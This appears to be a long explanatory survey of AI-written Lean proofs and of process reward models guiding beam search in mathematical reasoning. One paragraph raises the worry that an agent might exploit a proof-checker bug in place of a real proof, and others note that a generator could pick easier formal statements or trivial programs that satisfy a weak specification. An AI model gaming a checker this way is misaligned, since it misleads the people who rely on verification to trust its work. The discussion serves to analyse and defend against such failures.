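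Both projects translated theorems that mathematicians already accepted. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP instead settled a question that had been open since the 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from an n-by-n table of numbers. Both combine the same products of entries, but the permanent adds them all, while the determinant subtracts half of them. There are fast methods for the determinant, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that on November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that the permanent has no such method.

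Anthropic's proof shows that the number of operations must grow at least as fast as exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. A fixed power n^k equals exp(k·log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows any multiple of log n, so no fixed power of n is enough. Both proofs come with Lean versions, which Aaronson says certify them well beyond what a journal would normally demand. Anthropic's Lean version is about 73,000 lines long, according to *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026).

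Human reviewers are slower than proof checkers and miss more errors. They took two months to find a critical gap in Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Wiles needed about a year to repair it. Axiom's agents found 34 noteworthy problems in the published work on finite simple groups. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step. Cook (2026) notes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the published proof was wrong, although the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved the theorem a different way in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

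### How the checker guided the search

In the 1,000-agent run, each agent wrote a proof, checked it with Lean's tools and submitted it to a shared repository, where a grader checked it again. A rejection comes with an error message that can help the agent repair the proof. In the first run, one file failed with the message "Ambiguous term", and the agent worked out that two objects in the library were both called Gamma.

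Lean can also check part of a proof. The first run used a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a group at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could split a hard statement into easier ones and have Lean confirm that the easier ones implied the hard one, even before anyone had proved them. Other agents could then work on the easier statements in parallel.

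In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic reports that on the tenth day, Lean accepted one agent's 7,300-line proof on the first try. That completed a second statement and, four minutes later, a third that depended on the second. This step took a little over two hours, though the agents had estimated it would take weeks.

Agents could build on one another's proofs without rereading them, which would be unsafe with an ordinary verifier. If one in a thousand accepted theorems had been false, the final proof would have depended on about 30 false theorems.

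Anthropic also reports that Claude seems to use partial Lean proofs to test its hypotheses while looking for new results, much as it uses numerical simulations. But checking a proof does not determine what to try next. Claude's early attempts at Fermat's theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project, and the agents succeeded only after moving to Prove2Me.

### Checking the checker

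Prove2Me checked each proof separately, assuming the statements below it in the tree were true. Every proof could therefore be marked "Proved" even if two statements relied on each other. To rule this out, Anthropic's team recompiled every proof and then built the whole tree as one project. The build would have failed if the final theorem had used any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones, or if any proof had contained "sorry", the word that marks a gap in a Lean proof. A clean build takes just under six hours on 96 processor cores, which is modest compared with 11 days of work by dozens of agents.

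The kernel is software and can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that people found very few serious ones for years, until AI models became good at finding bugs in 2026 and several turned up in a short time. Some people worried that an agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the requested proof. Breitner has not seen one do so without being explicitly told to. The worry is still reasonable, because a bug that lets false proofs through gives the checker a nonzero false positive rate, and a capable generator might deliberately look for such a bug.

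The usual defence against accepting a false proof is to run several checkers written by different people, since the proof would then have to get past all of them. A 17-million-line AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went through this process in November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

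### The formal statement and the intended one

A sound checker guarantees only the formal statement as written. According to Lean's manual, the check is meaningful only if that statement matches its intended meaning.

In the Fermat run, about an hour and a half before the proof was complete, one agent objected to a lemma that another had reviewed and passed. The lemma concerned maps between geometric objects whose points can be added. The argument for it needed the maps to respect addition, but the formal statement left that condition out, and without it the lemma was false.

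Angles on a circle show why the condition matters. Let F be any continuous map from the circle to itself, and G be F followed by a half-turn. F and G never agree, but doubling their output angles gives the same result because two half-turns make a full turn. Two continuous maps that respect addition both send the zero angle to zero, so if they agree after doubling, they must be the same map.

This mistake could only have wasted time, because a sound checker would never have accepted a proof of the false lemma. A formal statement that is true but weaker than people think is more dangerous, because the checker can accept a proof of it. The Fermat proof contains theorems labeled with the names of famous results, such as Ribet's and Mazur's, but proves only the special cases it needs. The project's documentation warns readers not to cite them as the general theorems.

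These restrictions do not weaken the final theorem. People wrote its one-line statement, and the build also derives the version in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. But Fermat's theorem is an easy case because its statement needs little more than whole numbers and powers. A theorem about more elaborate objects depends on many definitions, and an error in any of them can change the theorem's meaning.

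In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed nine days before:

1. The formal statement is correct.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that exact statement.
4. Several checkers accept the proof.

Software can settle the last three, but the first needs people who understand the subject. In this case, experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that the statement predated the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof.

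That protection is missing when the generator also writes the formal statement. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes how Axiom's system translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and then proves it. If such a system tried many translations and kept whichever it could prove, it would favour those that had accidentally made the problem easier, even with a perfect checker. Fixing the statement before the search begins prevents this. It also helps if people can easily compare the formal statement with the original. In Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, a 16-million-line version of a reference work on algebraic geometry, tags link every formal statement to the original text.

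### Correct proofs that nobody understands

Lean accepts any valid proof, even if the theorem is trivial or the proof is unreadable. About two in five theorem statements in the Fermat proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and Claude itself judged that the proof is not readable as mathematics. Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, called the result an extraordinary achievement in formalization. But he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

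In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that settled one of his favorite open problems. He presumes the proof is correct, partly because there is a Lean version, but expects to need some time to digest it.

### Software and tasks with no formal specification

The same method works for software if someone can state exactly what a program should do. One of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, Breitner's con-leche, is itself a formally verified program. It is unusually easy to specify because Lean's logic already defines which proofs it may accept.

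A formal specification can cover every possible input, which no practical test suite can, but it can also omit a requirement. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a generator searching for programs that pass the checker may well find that one. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For a large application, the list of requirements may be very long, and nobody may know all of them in advance. Developers can still prove narrower properties, such as that a program never reads memory it should not, but such a proof does not show that the program does what it is meant to do.

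Many tasks have no formal statement to prove, because nobody has an exact definition of a faithful summary or good medical advice. A checker might confirm a calculation inside such an answer, but people or fallible verifiers have to judge the rest.

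## Process reward models in beam search

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution written in ordinary language, so a search can drop a bad line of reasoning early and use the compute on better ones. Lean can similarly check one step of a proof before the rest is written, but a sound checker is never wrong about that step, while a PRM's score is a trained estimate. Beam search uses these scores after every step to decide which partial solutions to keep, so errors have many more chances to do harm than in best-of-N, which uses the scores only once, to pick a finished solution.

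### Step labels from people

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a PRM on human judgments. A generator based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to MATH problems one step per line, and people marked each step positive, negative or neutral. "Neutral" covered steps that were technically valid but misleading or a poor idea. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

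The training labels stop at the first wrong step. The only information they add to an outcome label is therefore the location of the first mistake in a wrong solution. They add nothing for a correct solution, because the outcome label already implies that every step is right. Stopping there also limits the labeling work, because without an answer key, a person has to find the first mistake anyway to decide that a solution is wrong.

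For labeling, the researchers mostly chose solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had the wrong final answer. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labeling them was likely to improve the PRM. In a smaller experiment that used a large PRM instead of human labelers, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

The PRM is a language model that predicts the label at the end of each step. A solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are correct. Best-of-N selection with the PRM, using up to 1,860 solutions per problem, solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. The PRM beat both an outcome reward model (ORM) and majority voting, and its lead grew with N. In these experiments, it only ranked finished solutions and did not guide a search.

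### Labels from completing partial solutions

Human step labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with more sampling. To label a step, a language model called the completer finishes the solution from that point several times, and a program compares each final answer with the key. This gives two possible labels:

- The hard estimate is 1 if at least one completion reaches the right answer, and 0 otherwise.
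- The soft estimate is the share of completions that reach the right answer.

If three of eight completions succeed, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.375. Wang and colleagues used eight completions per step and trained their PRM on the hard estimates for about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 solutions to MATH problems.

The labels were checked against 160 GSM8K steps marked by hand. The hard estimate, which labels a step positive if any completion from it reaches the right answer, was correct 86% of the time with four completions from a 70-billion-parameter completer. More completions made it less accurate, because the completer can recover from a wrong step or reach the right answer by luck. If 10% of completions from a wrong step reach the right answer, the step gets a positive label 34% of the time with four completions and 57% with eight.

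The opposite error occurs on hard problems. If the completer finishes correctly from a valid step only 5% of the time, there is a 66% chance that eight completions will all fail and the step will get a negative label. The labels therefore depend on the completer's ability as well as on the step, and Wang and colleagues found that larger completers produced better labels.

Even so, on MATH their PRM was better than one trained on PRM800K at choosing among a Llama 2 model's solutions. They attribute this to having four times as much data and to PRM800K's solutions coming from GPT-4, whose solutions differ from those of the models they tested. When the generator and PRM each had 70 billion parameters, accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew to 256, but when each had 7 billion, it tended to fall.

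Label quality also affects beam search. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compared several PRMs in a search that scored 16 to 48 candidates at each step. It reports that a PRM trained on pseudo-labels, which are machine-made substitutes for real step labels, did substantially worse than the others, and that its results varied more with the number of candidates.

### A correct step and a promising path

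Human labels record whether a step is correct, while labels from completions estimate whether a path is likely to succeed. Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One solution starts by pairing 1 with 100 and 2 with 99, and another starts with 1 + 2 = 3 and 3 + 3 = 6. Both are correct so far, but the second needs 97 more additions, and a model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes will probably get one wrong.

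Beam search chooses which partial solutions to extend, so the chance that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer is the more useful score. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) points out that ordinary reward models may not account for where an incomplete path leads. An outcome-supervised value model (OVM) learns to predict this chance from final-answer labels alone. In training, every partial solution carries the label of the full solution it came from, so the best possible prediction is the share of its continuations that end correctly. The verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021 made a prediction after every token and learned from its labels in the same way.

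The chance that a step leads to a correct answer depends on which model continues from it, but whether the step itself is correct does not. If a path requires a long addition, a stronger model might complete it without error, so an estimate learned from a weaker model's solutions would undervalue the path.

### One round of beam search

Suppose a search keeps two partial solutions at a time and the generator proposes four next steps for each, so the PRM scores eight candidates.

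Suppose also that three of the eight paths are valid, meaning the generator has a realistic chance of reaching the right answer from them. The PRM scores these 0.80, 0.76 and 0.72, and the other five 0.91, 0.83, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.41. Valid paths score higher on average, at 0.76 compared with 0.66. But the two highest scores belong to invalid paths, so the search keeps those two and drops all three valid ones. Every later step then builds on a mistake, and searching further from them is unlikely to help.

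Best-of-N would have completed all eight solutions, so the right answer would have been available and the verifier could have judged the complete reasoning, though it might still have chosen a wrong one. Beam search chooses earlier, when the verifier can see only part of the reasoning, but it saves the compute needed to finish the three candidates that scored 0.60 or less, all of which were invalid.

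### Small risks at every step

Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyze how this risk grows with the length of a solution. The search succeeds only if it keeps a valid path at every step. If it has the same chance δ of losing all of them at each of T steps, the chance of losing them at some point is 1 − (1 − δ)^T:

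| Risk at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

A PRM that looks reliable on single steps can fail on most long solutions. The risk of error varies from step to step. Joo and Klabjan assume that scores are noisiest at the start, when the final answer is furthest away.

Proposing more next steps makes it more likely that at least one is valid, but it also gives the process reward model more chances to score an invalid one too highly. If each proposal has a 20% chance of being valid, the chance that none is valid falls from 41% with four proposals to 3% with 16, while the average number of invalid proposals rises from about 3 to 13. A weak generator makes this worse because fewer of its proposals are valid.

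Joo and Klabjan show that keeping more partial solutions reduces the risk of losing every valid path but doesn't remove it. If the search keeps four, it loses every valid path only when at least four invalid ones outscore the best valid one.

The analysis treats the loss of all valid paths as final, which is too strict for some generators. A generator can write "that can't be right" and start again, so a path with an error may still reach the right answer. How much this helps depends on how often the generator detects its mistakes.

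### Ahead with one sample, behind with 32

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared beam search with repeated sampling, which draws full solutions independently. It used Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators on GSM8K and MATH. The verifiers were a PRM, which judged whether steps were correct, and an OVM, which estimated the chance of success.

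With one sample per problem, beam search was far ahead of repeated sampling, by more than 20 percentage points with the PRM on GSM8K. The lead shrank as the number of samples grew, and by 32 samples repeated sampling was ahead. Beam search did worse on hard problems and on problems unlike those in the verifier's training data. The journal version, *On the Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Beam Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), narrows the title's claim from verifier-guided search in general to beam search.

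To see how such a reversal can happen, suppose a generator solves a certain kind of problem on 30% of its tries, while beam search solves it 90% of the time but loses every valid path in the other 10%, however many samples it draws. With one sample each, beam search leads by 60 percentage points. At seven samples, repeated sampling overtakes it, with a 92% chance of at least one correct solution. Each independent sample is a new chance to solve the problem, whereas solutions from a beam share their early steps and can all fail together.

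A search can fail because the generator never proposes a valid path or because the verifier drops the valid paths it is given. With the OVM as the verifier, Yu and colleagues attribute between 77% and 89% of failures to the verifier's selection. A better generator would therefore have directly fixed only a minority of these failures, although it would also have given the verifier more valid paths to keep.

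In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) found a related weakness across several reasoning tasks. Reward models became worse at telling good solutions from bad ones as the number of samples grew, and they also performed worse when the search was very diverse.

Yu and colleagues measured coverage rather than the accuracy of a selected answer, which limits the conclusions their experiment supports. Selection methods often miss the correct solution among many samples, so repeated sampling can have the highest coverage without having the highest accuracy.

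They also built the verifiers from the generators, so the verifiers were no smaller than the generators and were weak only in that they made errors. The experiment therefore shows that a verifier of the generator's size can spoil a beam search, but not whether a smaller one would do so sooner.

### Final accuracy against best-of-N

Two other studies compared final-answer accuracy. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and its matching PRM on 23 mathematics benchmarks. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7%. Beam search, which kept four partial solutions and proposed six next steps for each, reached 71.9% at best. The difference was not statistically significant, but beam search and the other tree searches generated considerably more text. Coverage for the eight samples was 79.8%, so better selection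 could have raised best-of-8 accuracy by up to 7 points.

When the search kept only one path, raising the number of proposals from 6 to 20 did not improve accuracy, which was 71.6% with 6 and 71.2% with 20. Both were significantly below best-of-8. If the PRM had ranked next steps correctly, the extra proposals should have helped.

Cinquin and colleagues attribute this to unreliable early scores. The correlation between the PRM's score and a correct answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps before the end. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect estimate of the chance of success predicts the outcome less well when many steps remain. The weak correlation near the end is better evidence against the PRM, as are the generally lower correlations on benchmarks other than GSM8K and MATH, the two the PRM was trained on.

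Joo and Klabjan tested two smaller generators, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, with a 1.5-billion-parameter PRM. The beam kept a quarter of the 16 or 64 candidates at each step. These are the accuracies on their two larger problem sets:

| Generator and problems | Best-of-16 | Beam search, 16 | Best-of-64 | Beam search, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM8K | 87.3% | 87.4% | 88.4% | 87.5% |
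| Qwen, MATH-500 | 75.2% | 72.4% | 76.8% | 76.6% |
| Phi, GSM8K | 89.3% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Phi, MATH-500 | 63.4% | 63.2% | 65.8% | 66.4% |

The experiments also used two sets of 30 questions from the AIME, a difficult high-school competition. Across all four problem sets and both generators, beam search with 16 candidates was behind in six of eight comparisons. With 64 candidates, it was ahead in four, all with Phi, and behind in three.

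Here beam search did relatively better with the larger budget, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found for coverage. One possible reason is that the larger beam kept 16 partial solutions instead of four, so more invalid paths had to outscore the valid ones to eliminate them. The studies also used different measures, generators and PRMs. They do not support a general rule about which method works better at a given budget, but they show that scoring every step often brings no gain over scoring finished solutions.

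### A limit on the number of candidates

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive an estimate of how many candidates a scorer can handle in one round. They assume that one of n candidates is correct, that it is better than the others by Δ, and that the scorer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score.

The correct candidate's score is a single noisy draw, so on average the noise does not raise it. The best wrong candidate is the maximum of n − 1 draws, and by the extreme-value approximation used earlier for best-of-N, noise raises its score by about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). The two expected scores are equal when this bonus equals Δ. Solving for n gives the limit:

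n = 1 + exp(Δ² / (2σ²)).

In their experiments, a beam of width k proposes k next steps for each of its k partial solutions, which makes k² candidates. The largest width within the limit is therefore the square root of n, rounded down:

| Quality gap divided by noise (Δ/σ) | Limit on candidates | Largest beam width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | about 8.4 | 2 |
| 3 | about 91 | 9 |

Because the ratio is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much larger search. Raising the ratio from 2 to 3 multiplies the limit by about 11. Dalal and colleagues therefore advise developers to improve the scorer before widening the beam.

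They call the limit cautious, since a real pool may contain several correct candidates and a beam keeps more than one. They expect search beyond the limit to make results worse, but that does not follow from their assumptions. With a ratio of 2 and 91 candidates, more than ten times the limit, the correct candidate still gets the top score about a third of the time, while a random pick would find it one time in 91. Selection gets harder as wrong candidates accumulate, but it remains better than choosing at random as long as the noise is the same for all candidates. The limit is best read as the point where the top score becomes untrustworthy.

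### Perplexity and a PRM as guides

Dalal and colleagues compared two scorers on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects that include mathematics, medicine and logic. The first scorer was perplexity, a measure of how surprising a model finds a text. The generator scored its own reasoning, and the search favored the least surprising text, so this method needs no separate verifier. The second was a 7-billion-parameter PRM from the Math-Shepherd project. The generators had 7 or 8 billion parameters. These are the percentages of questions they answered correctly:

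| Generator | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

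At width 1 nothing is selected, so the scorer makes no difference. Wider beams helped all three generators when the PRM did the scoring, but didn't meaningfully help any of them when perplexity was used instead. The standard errors reach 3.7 points at width 4, so the sizes of the gains and losses are uncertain, but the contrast between the scorers is consistent.

The experiment stopped at width 4, or 16 candidates per round, because one run on one subject at that width took about a week on one GPU. Accuracy with the PRM was highest at this width for every generator, so the experiment did not show the decline that the theory predicts for the PRM. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ. They inferred from the results that perplexity has a low ratio and the PRM a higher one, so the results are consistent with the formula but do not test it.

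The losses with perplexity suggest that its errors are not just random noise. If correct steps scored higher on average and the noise were the same for all steps, selection should have helped at least a little. Wrong steps may have scored higher on average, or their scores may have varied more. Either could happen when a model writes a familiar-sounding mistake with great confidence. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Under Attack* that PRMs can also give high scores to fluent but invalid reasoning.

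Dalal and colleagues suggest two checks before widening a beam. The first is to measure the gap between the two highest scores in each round. On biology questions with Mistral, perplexity separated the top two candidates by less than 0.1 in 44% of rounds, so a little noise could have changed their order. This check needs no labels, but it misses a scorer that rates wrong candidates well above the rest. The second is to compare widths 1 and 2 on a small set of questions with known answers. That would have shown that perplexity was useless here, though a gain at width 2 would not show how much further the beam could safely be widened.

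### Process and outcome scores in 14 subjects

Most evidence that PRMs beat ORMs comes from mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared them on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law and health. They trained four verifiers from the same base model: an ORM and a PRM that gave scores directly, and an ORM and a PRM that wrote out a check first. All four chose among finished solutions by best-of-N, so the results do not show which would guide a beam search better.

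In mathematics, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, as in earlier work, but the two were about equal across the 14 subjects. The ORM that wrote out its checks did best overall, while the PRM that wrote out its checks was not competitive.

Lee and colleagues give three reasons for the PRMs' poor results:

- **Length.** A PRM that scores a solution by its worst step has more chances to go wrong on a long one. If it wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it will flag at least one step in 18% of correct 10-step solutions and in 55% of correct 40-step solutions.
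- **Recovered errors.** PRM training usually treats everything after the first mistake as wrong, but models sometimes notice a mistake and correct it. In a benchmark of mathematics solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step and still reached the right answer. The PRMs judged these especially badly.
- **Label noise.** Human step labels are expensive in fields such as law and medicine, so a language model had labeled the steps. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels in PRM800K, the direct PRM got much worse.

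The PRM that wrote out its checks tolerated flipped labels better, but its training data lost many long examples to filtering. The filter kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels, which is harder to achieve for a long solution. This was a problem because the PRM had to judge long solutions at test time.

A PRM may reject a solution that contains an error but still reaches the correct final answer. The rejection is right if two errors cancelled out, because the reasoning is unsound even though the benchmark counts the answer as correct, but it is wrong if the generator found and fixed its error. In beam search, the PRM can't distinguish these cases when it scores the faulty step, because the generator has not yet written the step that might correct it.

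## Searching with step scores that may be wrong

More accurate step scores would prevent many, but not all, of beam search's failures. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) give an example in which beam search drops the best path even though every score is exact. They also propose a search that can return to earlier steps.

### A good first step with a low average

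In the example, a partial solution's score is the average reward the generator would get by finishing it as it normally does. PRMs trained on completions estimate roughly the same average.

Suppose the generator writes 20 digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. An answer that starts with 1 earns a reward of 1/512. An answer that starts with 0 earns a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise.

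After a first digit of 0, the chance of ending in ten zeros is 1 in 1,024, so the score is 1/1,024. After a 1, the score is 1/512. The next nine digits do not affect the reward, so these scores stay the same through the tenth digit. By then, 512 different partial solutions start with 1, enough to fill a beam of width 512. The search therefore drops every path that starts with 0, and its final reward is 1/512. A method that sampled answers in proportion to the generator's probability times the reward would earn the full reward a third of the time.

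Beam search fails here because each step's score is the average reward over its continuations, so a step that rarely leads to an excellent continuation can still score low. Beam search would succeed, even at width one, if the score were the best reward still reachable from that step, but that is much harder to estimate by sampling.

The example also depends on graded rewards. If every answer is simply right or wrong, an exact score is the chance of success. That chance is an average over the possible next steps, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the current partial solution. A beam search that considers every next step would then always end in a right answer. On problems with an answer key, the search therefore fails because of errors in the scores or because the generator never proposes the good steps.

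### How small errors build up

A simple alternative to beam search is to sample each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability times the step's score. When the scores are exact, this forward-only sampling returns each answer with the intended probability.

Small verifier errors can add up to a large distortion over a long solution. Suppose answers consist of the letters a, b and c, and every answer without a c is equally good. If the verifier overrates partial solutions ending in "a" by 10%, forward-only sampling picks "a" 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The total variation distance between the sampled and intended distributions, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), is about 0.19 for answers of 100 letters, 0.55 for 1,000 and 0.98 for 10,000.

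All these answers are still correct, but a verifier that detects mistakes late can also reduce accuracy. Rohatgi and colleagues built a task with up to ten blocks of digits, in which the generator had to make each choice one digit before a partly trained verifier could evaluate it. A forward-only sampler that guesses at each choice would complete ten blocks on average once in 1,024 attempts.

### A random walk that can go back

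Their remedy, called VGB, treats the possible partial solutions as a tree and walks around it at random:

1. Start with an empty solution.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to the generator's probability of writing it times the verifier's score for the solution with that step added.
3. Give the option of deleting the latest step a weight equal to the score of the current partial solution.
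4. Pick one of these moves with probability proportional to its weight, and repeat.

Suppose the current partial solution scores 0.4 and has two possible next steps. The generator gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the extended solutions would score 0.2 and 0.1. Multiplying each probability by its score gives forward weights of 0.14 and 0.03, compared with 0.4 for going back, so the walk goes back about 70% of the time. If the scores were exact, the forward weights would add up to the current score and the walk would go back half the time. It goes back more often whenever they add up to less.

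Backtracking keeps errors from building up. The walk enters an overrated step more often, but the step's high score also makes the walk more likely to move back out. In the long run, how often the walk visits each finished answer depends only on the generator's probability and the answer's final score. Errors in the earlier scores affect how long the walk takes. Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum introduced a special case of this walk in 1989.

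### The guarantee and its price

The main guarantee requires the exact reward for finished answers and a score for every partial solution that is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. The number of moves then grows roughly as H²(1 + ε)⁴, where H is the number of steps in a solution, so scores that may be wrong by a factor of two multiply the bound by 16. A walk may stop at an unfinished solution. Repeating it until it ends at a finished one raises the total to about H³, though a refinement brings this back to H². Drawing whole answers until one is good can take exponentially many attempts in H.

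When a walk goes back about as often as forward, the number of moves it needs grows with the square of the distance. On average, such a walk needs 289 moves to get 17 steps from its start.

A second guarantee requires a limit only on the average error over good answers, and it does not need the exact final reward. But the search may take up to about H⁵ moves, and the guarantee is much weaker. For 17 steps, with ε = 1, it ensures only that answers making up 90% of the intended distribution each get at least 1/32,640 of their probability under that distribution.

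### Accuracy and variety on bracket sequences

Rohatgi and colleagues tested the walk on sequences of matched brackets. They trained a small language model mostly on square brackets, then asked it to complete an opening that contained only round ones. A verifier trained on 10,000 of the model's completions guided each method, and the researchers drew 3,000 completions per method:

| Method | Accuracy | Different correct answers | Average steps |
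|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Forward-only sampling | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Best of 8 candidates for each token | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Walk with backtracking | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |
| Walk with momentum | 96.4% | 120 | 78 |

("Steps" counts moves for the walks and sampled tokens for the other methods. Momentum makes a walk less likely to reverse direction.)

Always keeping the highest-scoring token (beam search at width one) was more accurate than the basic walk and used a third as much compute, but it kept returning the same few answers. The walk is therefore more useful when a later stage needs varied candidates. Adding momentum made the walk's answers somewhat less varied. In a separate test, the walk with momentum matched the intended proportions no better than forward-only sampling.

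If finished answers can be checked reliably, a simpler option is to sample from the generator until one passes. In a test on 12 openings, the basic walk needed fewer steps on average than this repeated sampling on ten of them. The averages for each opening ranged from 315 to 508 steps for the walk and from 276 to 981 for repeated sampling.

Backtracking helps only if the scores drop soon enough after a mistake. In the bracket task, the average score dropped soon after the first error. In the Python test case task, the walk lost its advantage when the verifier used only the generator's internal state at the latest token instead of an average over all the tokens written so far.

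### Losing the best path and misjudging the finished answers

He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, keep beam search and ask how much reward it can lose. Their search ranks partial solutions by the generator's own probability, without a process verifier, and uses a reward model only to choose among the finished answers. It estimates the probabilities by sampling N next tokens from each partial solution. A rare token that happens to be sampled can look much more likely than it is, so their version discards tokens that appear in too small a share of the samples.

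True rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best answer earns 1. He and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at most

(chance that the search loses the best answer) + ε_opt + 2√C̄ · ε_RM.

Here ε_opt is the reward model's error on the best answer, and ε_RM is its root-mean-square error on the generator's ordinary answers. C̄ is one divided by the probability that the generator writes the best answer in a single try. The chance of losing that answer is at most

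L·exp(−N/(2CL²)) + (2C/b)·exp(−κ²N/(48C)),

where L is the answer's length in tokens, b is the beam width, C is one divided by the generator's lowest probability for any token of the best answer, and κ measures how clearly the generator prefers the best path.

The first term is the risk that the filter removes a correct token, and the second is the risk that the beam drops the best path. Doubling the beam width halves the bound on the second risk, and taking more samples reduces both exponentially. Neither change affects the reward model's error.

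Suppose the best answer has ten tokens and the generator gives each a probability of one half, so that C = 2 and C̄ = 1,024. With κ = 1, a beam of four and 2,800 samples per partial solution, the chance of losing the best answer is under 1%. But a reward model with a typical error of only 0.01 can add as much as 0.64 to the shortfall, however much the system searches. With 20 tokens, that error would have to be below 0.0005 for the bound to be informative. Such small errors matter because an answer the generator writes once in 1,024 tries can have a badly wrong score with little effect on the reward model's average error. He and colleagues also construct problems where the loss is actually of this order, so the term does not come only from a loose proof.

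The guarantee relies on the strong assumption that the generator makes every opening of the best answer clearly more probable than any other opening of the same length. Under that assumption, taking the most probable token each time would find the best answer. As He and colleagues show, returning the most probable answer in the final beam removes the reward-model error from the bound, so the reward model is not needed where their assumption holds. The assumption may often fail on real questions. When Dalal and colleagues guided beams by the generator's own perplexity, wider beams brought no meaningful gain.

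He and colleagues also show theoretically that without the filter, the search can need a number of samples that grows with C² instead of roughly with C. But their example requires far more than 6 million possible tokens, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has about 150,000. In simulations with an artificial generator, the filtered search had its largest advantage when a single attempt succeeded only 1% of the time.

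### Guided sampling followed by a vote

*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses step scores to influence sampling but leaves the final choice to a majority vote. Its verifier gives two scores, one for whether the latest step is correct and one for how likely the solution is to end in the right answer. On a problem about prime numbers, beam search guided only by step correctness kept listing more terms of a sequence. Almost every step scored 1.000, but the search never reached the argument needed to solve the problem.

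At each step, the method works as follows:

1. The generator proposes a next step.
2. The system multiplies the two scores, raises the product to a power α, and accepts the step with that probability.
3. If it rejects the step, the generator proposes another, up to five in all.
4. If it rejects all five, it picks one at random, favoring those with higher scores.

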